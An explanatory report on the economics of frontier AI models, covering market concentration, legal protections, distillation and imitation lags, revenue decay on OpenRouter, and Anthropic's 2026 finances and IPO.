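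By 2026 the market for frontier models was concentrated, as predicted. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead, with a handful of others in contention. OpenAI and Anthropic began as independent start-ups, although large technology companies financed both.

The prediction about newcomers has been less accurate. Moonshot is a young company, yet its K3 came close to the frontier. According to CNAS, most of the leading open models are now Chinese, so the pressure that Azoulay and colleagues hoped would come from one American giant comes from several Chinese companies instead. Moonshot lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted K3, so its success doesn't refute the framework. User feedback also seems to protect developers less than it might have, since new models would probably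 lose market share more slowly if feedback gave the leader a growing advantage.

### Secrets and the people who know them

AI developers have strengthened secrecy more than any other protection. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that most AI companies shared their research on model design quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that competition then led them to stop. The leading American companies now keep their best models' weights, training data and many of their methods secret.

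A leak can permanently end the protection that secrecy provides. In early 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and within a month outside developers had adapted them in many ways. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of 2023 descended from Llama. Meta couldn't take the weights back, and it released its later Llama models openly.

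In the United States, trade-secret law lets a company sue a competitor that obtains its secrets by improper means, provided that the company took reasonable steps to protect them. The law does not stop a competitor from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product it bought. This gap is large because managers in the Yale survey rated doing their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology.

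Employees who change jobs can also take know-how to a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. A researcher can therefore move from one company to the other and use general skills and experience there, though not specific secrets. The two are hard to tell apart. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get trade secrets. To win such a case, a company has to show that its competitor acquired or used a secret, not just that a new employee knew it.

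It is unclear whether distillation could count as stealing a trade secret. A company that pays for a model's answers and studies them is much like one that buys a machine and takes it apart, which is legal. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect public insurance quotes on a large enough scale could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument against a competitor that used thousands of fake accounts to question its model.

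### Patents and copyright

Patents do little to stop anyone from building a competing model. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the rest of the industry adopted it even though Google obtained a patent on it. Azoulay and colleagues add that much AI research may be too abstract to patent under American law and that the patent office is slow compared with the field. They compare patents on AI methods to lottery tickets, which are cheap enough to buy even though most will never pay out.

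A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because competitors train their models on private servers, where the patent holder can't see which methods they use. Patents may still be useful in negotiations. Levin and colleagues note that new semiconductor companies built up patents so that established ones would have to trade licences with them. A patent used this way protects its owner's freedom to operate but doesn't bring in much profit.

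Copyright covers the software that a developer's engineers write to train and run a model, but whether it covers the weights is unsettled. American copyright requires a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. A developer could argue that people chose the data, the design and the training goals, much as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology.

This uncertainty matters most for open-weight models that come with conditions. The licence for Meta's Llama models excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Korinek and Vipra read as a way of keeping other social networks from benefiting. If copyright doesn't protect weights, Meta could enforce that condition against a company that accepted the licence, but it would have a much weaker case against one that got a copy from someone else.

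The law on outputs is clearer. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that AI-generated material has copyright only where a person determined enough of its expressive content, which writing a prompt usually doesn't do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers any rights in the answers they receive. A company that distils one of their models is therefore copying text that probably has no copyright and that the developer wouldn't own if it did.

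Copyright in other people's work may protect large developers more than their own copyrights do. If courts require AI companies to license their training data, Azoulay and colleagues expect that only companies with enough money and legal expertise will be able to assemble good datasets.

### Contracts that forbid copying

Because copyright offers little protection, the main legal barrier to distillation is a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. According to CNAS, all three have reported that Chinese companies did so anyway, and all three are trying to block them by technical means. In April 2026 the White House announced an initiative against such distillation.

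A developer's contract binds only customers who accept it, not a company that trains on answers other people have posted online. An American developer may also struggle to collect damages from a company in China. American courts might limit the contract too. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the social network X could not use its terms of service to stop a data company from copying public posts, because X would in effect be claiming a copyright it did not own. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI answers, although a developer's customers have agreed to its terms much more explicitly than visitors to a public website have.

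A developer can also use contracts to sell permission to copy its model. Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini into a better version of Apple's assistant, Siri, according to The Free Press (2026). Companies would have less reason to pay for such permission if they could legally distil any model they had access to.

### Compute, distribution and products

High fixed costs keep most companies out of the market regardless of the law. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for the largest models had roughly tripled each year over the previous 15 years. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the 350,000 Nvidia chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would cost about $10 billion at retail prices.

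Compute also limits what a competitor can do with a copied model, because the model uses compute for every answer. But a competitor with enough money can buy it. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on a popular leaderboard.

Some of the profit that scale protects goes to chip and cloud suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold about two thirds of the cloud market, according to CNAS. Google is in the strongest position because it designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and can put its models into products that people already use. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to rent much of their computing capacity from companies that also develop competing models.

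Distribution protects a developer when customers don't bother to switch. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and the Microsoft products based on OpenAI's models took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024 Google had almost caught up in quality, and users comparing answers side by side would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time, but OpenAI still had far more users and revenue. This protection is probably strongest among chatbot users and weakest among software developers who buy through a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

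Products built around a model could be harder to leave than the model itself. For example, a company that has organised its work around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, would have to retrain staff and rebuild connections to other systems to replace it. CNAS points out that customers could be loyal to either the application or the model, since they might keep an application while its maker swaps the model underneath. In that case the profit would go to the application's maker, and an AI developer would benefit only if it also made the application.

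*Up the Stack*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, compares AI with earlier infrastructure industries. The companies that built railways, electricity networks, telecoms and airlines rarely kept much of the value they created. In the late 1990s the capacity of fibre-optic networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years and prices crashed. The essay concludes that AI companies will keep their profits only if they become more like enterprise software companies, whose customers find it hard to leave.

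A popular product can still lose money. OpenAI's video app Sora was an early hit, but it cost more to run than it could earn.

### Whether a margin on models can last

Korinek and Vipra have repeatedly had to revise their description of the market. Their first draft, in September 2023, described one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By April 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek 2024) described two companies at the frontier, which they expected to have some market power while everyone behind them competed hard. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price only covers the cost of supply.

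The AI market could tip towards one or two companies. Digital platforms went through years of costly competition before a few survivors began to earn large profits. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, although the AI market is also growing quickly. AI also has a source of concentration that platforms lacked, because a company with better models can use them to build its next ones faster. If AI research becomes mostly automated, a small lead could grow.

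Silicon Continent argues the opposite, that AI developers face customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who each dominate their own market. It expects the profits to go to hardware makers and to companies that deploy AI in businesses.

CNAS describes a range of possible AI markets, from monopoly to commodity. In a commodity market, companies such as DeepSeek would copy frontier models so quickly and cheaply that progress could stall. In a middle case, a small market for the most capable models exists beside a much larger one for models that are good enough. In one illustration, the cheaper models reach about 80 per cent of frontier performance at about 10 per cent of the price. Open-weight models already have about 30 per cent of the market, by one estimate CNAS cites, at prices about 90 per cent lower than those of closed equivalents.

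The evidence so far is consistent with developers having to keep improving their models to maintain their margins. The price of using a model has stayed fairly steady in recent years while quality has risen, so a developer with a better new model can still charge a good price for it. But a closed competitor or an open-weight model usually catches up within months. Charging more than a model costs to run also doesn't guarantee an overall profit. CNAS reports that current models probably lose money once research and training are included, and that investor documents project profits for Anthropic in 2028 and for OpenAI in 2030. Those forecasts depend on the companies staying ahead, or on having products that customers keep using even when a competitor's model is just as good.

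### What a law could take away

A legislature could abolish patents on AI methods and rule out copyright in weights without reducing developers' profits much, because developers rely on neither. Refusing to enforce contracts that forbid distillation would reduce profits more. Even then, a developer could close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer can use or keep its best model private. To prevent that, a government would have to require the developer to serve its competitors. Korinek and Vipra make a similar suggestion, that AI may one day need the non-discrimination rules that apply to electricity companies.

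Weakening trade-secret law would make it legally safer for a competitor to use stolen information, but the developer could still keep its files secret. Only a duty to publish would end that secrecy. A government could enforce such a duty for weights, which are files that anyone can copy. Publishing a description of the training method would reveal less, because some of the know-how exists only in the habits of the staff.

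Governments can weaken the advantages of scale and distribution but can't abolish them. They could ban exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers, or pay for compute that smaller companies can use, but training a frontier model would still be expensive. Common technical standards would make it easier to change supplier, but people would still stay with products they know. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) treats easy switching as one of the conditions for AI to raise productivity across the economy, so governments may adopt such standards for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI development.

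No law can remove the time a competitor needs to train its own model, but a government could shorten a developer's lead by delaying the release of a finished model while competitors keep working on theirs.

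## How fast rivals copy frontier models, and by what routes

In 2026 the best open-weight models have matched the scores of closed models roughly two to six months after those models went on sale. Competitors catch up through published research, staff who change employers, distillation and open weights, and by rediscovering the same methods themselves. Most developers probably use several of these routes at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

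### What competitors learn from each route

A published paper describes an idea and gives some evidence that it works. It seldom includes the training data or failed experiments, and readers need skilled engineers and plenty of compute to use the idea.

Researchers who change employers can fill in much of what papers omit, such as how to keep a large training run stable or which promising methods turned out to be useless, but they can't lawfully bring code, weights or data. This route is hard to measure because outsiders can't tell which of a company's ideas came from new employees.

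Distillation teaches a competitor's model how the original responds to the questions the competitor asks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that solved less than 1 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Training it on questions and final answers raised its score to 3 per cent, while training it on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. On a harder set of problems, worked solutions raised its score to only 12 to 16 per cent, against 11 per cent with questions and final answers alone. A larger model would probably have learned more, but distillation seems to transfer a way of working more easily than the ability to solve hard problems. The small model learned less from summaries of the solutions than from full solutions, so a developer can reduce copying by hiding its model's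 full reasoning, but can't prevent it.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware gets its full capability at once. The weights don't reveal how to train a better model, and none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla checked came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can still adapt the weights. In August 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

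Competitors can also reach the same result independently, and a release helps them by showing that the result is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from customers. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and published a training method that rewarded the model for correct answers. OpenAI said at the time that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, so this case may combine rediscovery with copying.

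### How much distillation contributed to Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of extracting answers from its Claude models. According to Taboga, the company said they used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these targeted agentic reasoning, a model's ability to work through tasks with many steps.

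Collecting answers on that scale is cheap. Suppose each of the 3.4 million exchanges used 5,000 tokens, about the average for an OpenRouter request, and all tokens were priced at Fable 5's output rate of $50 per million. The total would be $850,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

The accusations grew after Moonshot launched K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI alleged that a top Chinese lab had distilled its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

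Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when K3 launched, which limits how much it could have contributed to K3. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's training before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stage, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, but they can't explain K3's design or the long training on general text that came first. Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models for longer.

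Outsiders can't work out a percentage from public data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, and that many recent models were trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models). Distillation probably shortened the Chinese developers' lag, especially on agentic tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that they depend on it.

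### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent measure of the imitation lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka on 3 December 2026. It measures the time from the first day that a closed model on sale had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

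| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag shows no steady trend across these releases. American developers have begun to disrupt the networks of accounts that competitors use for distillation, but no effect on the lag is visible yet, since K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than K3.

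The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December. On that date it scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag behind Fable 5.2 can't be measured until an open model matches it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its own index of many benchmarks. Mozilla reports that the gap has averaged eight points, or about four months. On 1 September 2026 it was five points, or about two and a half months at the same rate of progress.

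Mozilla's own estimate is that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It uses data from METR, which measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it. The best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. That is about 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models take 5.5 months to double their task length, so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. Open models have been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and it probably can't support that forecast.

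The measures differ partly because Raschka's figures give each open model's lag at release, when it is shortest, while the other two average the lag over time. If no open model passed K3 before K3.1 Pro arrived, the lag would have grown from 95 days to 195 over those hundred days, averaging 145 days, or nearly five months. The measures also use different tests, and an index of general ability and a measure of task length can rank the same models differently.

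All three measures count from when a closed model goes on sale, or at least becomes public. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Counting from the sale date is right for judging how long a developer can earn money before an open competitor arrives, but it understates how far ahead the developer's research is.

### Why equal scores don't bring equal sales

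K3 came within two points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the gap was larger on some of the work that businesses pay for. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on an expert-graded test of professional work, which means winning about 63 per cent of comparisons. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 per cent.

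Distillation may widen this difference between scores and usefulness. Taboga notes that a distilled model can approach the original's benchmark scores without learning how to recover when something goes wrong, and that investors mostly see the benchmarks.

In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 per cent of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge with open models, while 27 per cent named infrastructure costs and 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance. A company that buys a closed model usually gets hosting and security certificates with it.

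Usage can also mislead. Measured by tokens, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic earned more there than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, with between a third and two thirds of paid revenue. Customers give cheap models a lot of routine work and still pay much more for the best ones.

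### How quickly a model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues measured how much rival releases cost a developer. They rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly sales from 437 saved copies of its public rankings, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's capability from benchmarks and counted it as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth of those available at its launch.

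The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks and another quarter in the next eight. The speed varied by use. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in 29 weeks, but they lost none of their share of translation over the first year. Programming customers were also the most sensitive to capability, probably because a coding agent fails when its model does.

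To find out who took the lost share, the researchers used older versions whose prices had not changed as a baseline. They assumed that these versions were as attractive as before, so any share they lost must have gone to something else. They estimated that rivals' newer versions take about four fifths of the lost share. The estimate rests on only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year, and other reasonable definitions put the rivals' part at about two thirds. The rivals include closed developers that overtook the leader, so these losses measure competition in general and not just imitation.

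Price cuts on existing models explain almost none of the loss, because list prices rarely change after launch. But the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 per cent a year as newer models offered more capability for the money.

An advantage of one unit of capability multiplies a version's share by about 15, and the frontier advances by about one unit a year, so an unchanged version should lose over 90 per cent of its share in a year. The predicted decline is 2.78 log points a year, and the measured decline is 2.56.

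Market growth offset most of the loss in dollar terms on OpenRouter. The median frontier version still on sale there after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start.

A developer's lead in capability fades more slowly than a version's share. When a release put a developer ahead of the average of the five leading developers, the developer's lead fell from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The developer's revenue gain did not measurably fade over that year, though both estimates are imprecise. Spending on the data and methods behind the lead therefore keeps its value longer than spending on one version. If all of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 had gone into versions, about a fifth of it would have added to its stock of models, and the rest would have replaced value lost to competitors. If half had gone into longer-lived capability, about 36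 per cent of the spending would have added to the stock.

The study's finding that developers invest too little comes from comparing the profit a better model takes from rivals with the benefit users get without paying. Investment is too low when the ratio of the first to the second, (1 − a − s) / (1 − s), is below one. Here s is the developer's market share and a is the share of free and minor alternatives. With three developers holding 27 per cent each and the alternatives holding 19 per cent, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.73, or 0.74.

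The gap in capability between the frontier and the best open-weight version fell from 0.76 units to 0.39 over the sample. Zhang and colleagues' open-weight scenario applies a narrowing of that size to the market as it stood in spring 2026. The share of the alternatives would rise from 19 to 39 per cent. Customers would gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 per cent of a year's paid revenue, but the ratio would fall to 0.51, so developers would collect even less of the benefit of improving their models. Even if every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose about 66 per cent of its share to the alternatives in a year, up from 41 per cent. These numbers are rough, because the alternatives in the data are mostly free services and small models, while paid versions of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models count as ordinary rivals.

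The finding of too little investment depends on how sensitive customers are to price. The researchers couldn't measure this with an experiment, but every value they considered plausible gave the same result. The analysis also holds rivals' strategies fixed, although a simulated race between two developers showed too little investment as well. In the simulation, when a release cost 0.6 per cent of the market's yearly revenue, each developer released four versions a year, while a planner who counted customers' gains would have released six to twelve. The calculation includes only profits, costs and customers' benefits, so it omits any harm that faster development might cause.

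The OpenRouter data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps. Use of old versions may fall just as fast in those apps as on OpenRouter, because developers usually change the default model when they release a new one.

### Imitation in older industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator spent about 65 per cent of what the inventor had spent to develop and introduce the product, and took about 70 per cent as long. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, sometimes because the inventor had know-how that rivals lacked. Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent, and by about 30 per cent for drugs. Competitors still copied about 60 per cent of the successful patented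 products within four years.

A lag of a few months can make AI look much easier to copy than it is. Mansfield and colleagues timed the imitator's whole project, but AI developers train competing models at the same time, so the lag between them can be much shorter than the follower's project. If two developers each take a year to build a model and one starts four months later, the lag is four months even though the follower saved no time.

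Developers don't publish the budgets needed to calculate an equivalent of the 65 per cent figure for AI. Such a figure would help predict what happens if the leaders cut spending, because followers that mostly copy would soon slow down too, while those that do most of their own research could keep advancing the frontier. Moonshot's work on K3's design suggests that at least some followers do a good deal of research.

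### Why a developer would publish its weights

Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI have all published model weights, even though doing so helps their competitors. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* explains why with a two-period economic model. In the first period, a developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its AI model. A software company pays to use the AI model, adapts it for a product such as a coding assistant, and learns how it behaves. In the second period, a competing developer arrives and the software company can switch to the competitor.

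Openness makes a developer's model cheaper for a software company to adapt, so the company uses it more and gains experience that makes staying worthwhile. But the published tools and settings also make a competitor's model easier to adopt. The developer's best level of openness depends on how much the company's experience is worth.

If experience is worth little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer publishes everything to encourage use and charges a high fee until the customer leaves, which the paper calls Harvest. When experience is worth more, the developer can keep the customer by publishing less while still charging a high fee (Defend). When experience is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more, though not everything, because the customer will learn so much about the model that it won't want to leave (Dominate). Openness therefore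 falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable.

This explanation works only if an open developer charges for use even though other companies can host the same weights. Zhang and colleagues found that open-weight developers charged more than the cheapest other host about 86 per cent of the time. If the cheapest host's price is close to the cost of running the model, the implied median gross margin was 83 per cent for Alibaba, 19 per cent for Moonshot and 10 per cent for DeepSeek. However, a high list price doesn't show that many customers paid it.

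The two-period model fits an established developer better than a challenger such as Moonshot, which had fewer customers to lose when it published K3. The model still helps explain why companies change their minds about publishing weights. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026. OpenAI kept its best models closed and released separate open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The supply of open models that limits developers' returns could shrink if more companies decide that publishing weights is no longer profitable.

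### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Imitation has so far kept most leads short, but a lead could also help its owner get further ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing blocs of countries to find out when each happens. In a simplified version without limits on hardware, two gaps change each year:

change in technology gap = −f × technology gap + b × deployment gap

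change in deployment gap = −g × deployment gap + c × technology gap

Deployment means how widely a bloc uses AI in its economy. The numbers f and g measure how fast each gap closes through imitation and catching up. The number b measures how much a bloc's use of its technology improves that technology, and c measures how much improvements in the technology increase its use.

When f and g are positive, a lead fades if f × g is greater than b × c. Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year by itself, so f × g is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though competitors are still copying. A lead can also grow if the leader spends its extra income on hardware that competitors can't afford, or if better AI speeds up AI research enough to make f negative.

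Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of these numbers. Only about a fifth led back to equality, and between 39 and 62 per cent produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. Longer initial leads made extreme gaps more likely. But the high share of growing leads comes largely from the range Sytsma chose for the technology gap's own rate of change. The simulations drew this rate evenly from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, so the technology gap reinforced itself from the start in more than 60 per cent of runs. It did so in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap.

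In Zhang and colleagues' data, leads between AI developers closed at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, faster than any rate in that range. If f were 0.6 instead of 0.2 in the example, f × g would be 0.12 and the lead would fade even with b and c at 0.3. Knowledge may spread more slowly between blocs of countries than between companies, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The measured rate also comes from a period when people still did most AI research, and it could fall if models take over more of that work.

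## Who pays for frontier models and what they expect back

A frontier developer can pay for its next model with profit from its current ones, or with money from investors and lenders who expect larger profits later. Lower margins reduce current profit immediately, but they reduce outside funding only when investors lower their expectations. Large technology companies can also use money from other businesses, such as advertising, while chip makers and cloud companies may fund developers in order to sell them compute. Governments may want a lead over other countries, and some founders want to build AI for reasons other than money.

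Anthropic's accounts, published in October and November 2026 before its initial public offering, show how several of these sources combine.

### How Anthropic's sales caught up with its costs

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It spent $433 million on compute that year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by You, a researcher at Epoch AI. Revenue grew to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, but in the first half of 2025 it covered only about a third of operating costs, which include research.

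Sales nearly caught up in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took most of the figures below from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before a public share sale. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, minus the second-quarter figures.

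| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating costs | Compute (part of operating costs) | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 10.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 17.5 | nearly 10 | −0.6 |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the last seven. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

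Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that was not money it spent. Franzen attributes about $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar financing, which became more valuable as the company did.

Customers now pay for a lot of research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve its customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That left about $13.9 billion. The rest of the compute bill came to about $6.5 billion, and most of it went to research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even after Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, its current models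 earned enough to pay for the compute behind the next ones. Salaries and other costs used up what remained.

Anthropic's employees also take part of their pay in shares. The company's adjusted profit for the half-year, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, was $2.3 billion better than its reported result. Staff who accept shares in place of cash are in effect investors, and they would want more cash if they expected the shares to be worth less.

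### Customers' money and investors' money

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of investors' money, while its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21 billion. On these figures, customers have paid for roughly two thirds of its spending. But more than three quarters of that revenue arrived in the first six months of 2026. Until then, investors paid most of the costs, and without them Anthropic would have had no Claude model to sell.

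OpenAI also depends on investors, and probably for longer. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and it is not expected to make a profit until 2030. Its compute spending has roughly tripled each year, while Anthropic's has quadrupled.

The remaining money still affects what Anthropic can do. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Suppliers are more willing to build data centres for a customer with that much cash, so investors' money can support spending on them long before Anthropic uses it.

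### What the new shareholders bought

On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Existing shareholders were selling a small part of these, so Anthropic would have received between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83, of which it was selling 956 million for about $79 billion. The whole sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day of trading.

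Anthropic's IPO price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin that quarter was 15 per cent. At the same revenue and margin, it would take nearly 150 years to earn $1.5 trillion. Buyers at $83 were paying for future growth, so the price is sensitive to how much of AI's future value they think Anthropic can keep.

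They had some reason for confidence. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and some investors believe these customers will be hard to dislodge. PitchBook's June investor note, *Anthropic* (2026), argued that leads on benchmarks halve within six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer, because companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. It also argued that open-weight models don't replicate those connections or the support that comes with them. The growth in spending is a weak test of this argument, though, because customers were greatly expanding their use of AI, and a company can spend nine times as much with Anthropic while giving even more work to another provider.

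Competition has already affected Anthropic's revenue. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, assuming customers would have bought as much at the higher prices. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might have to cut prices further.

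The economist Bertin Martens calculates how large an economy must be to repay investment in AI. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, supposes that digital companies invest $1 trillion in AI and that this raises the output of the whole economy by 2.7 per cent. If the companies keep all of the gain, an economy of $37 trillion is large enough to repay them. If they keep half, the economy must be twice as large, or roughly the size of all the advanced economies together. If they keep a quarter, it must be larger than the world economy that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2029. Martens counts only one year of gains, which overstates the size needed when an investment pays off over many years. But however long the gains last, halving the share that the companies keep doubles the gain that AI must produce to repay them.

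The new shareholders have little direct control over what Anthropic spends. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. If shareholders decided that frontier research was a waste of money, they could sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they probably couldn't make the company stop. Anthropic has so much cash that it might not need to ask them for more for several years.

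### Promises to suppliers

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, about $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

The first year's payments are about equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year up to 2030. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned roughly two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and it would need about $230 billion of revenue a year to keep that ratio. It would reach that level in a little over three years if revenue grew 10 per cent a quarter, or in under ten months at 47 per cent a quarter.

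Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Usage-based sales supplied 80 per cent of first-half revenue, and many customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which lowers its margin now but makes future revenue more certain.

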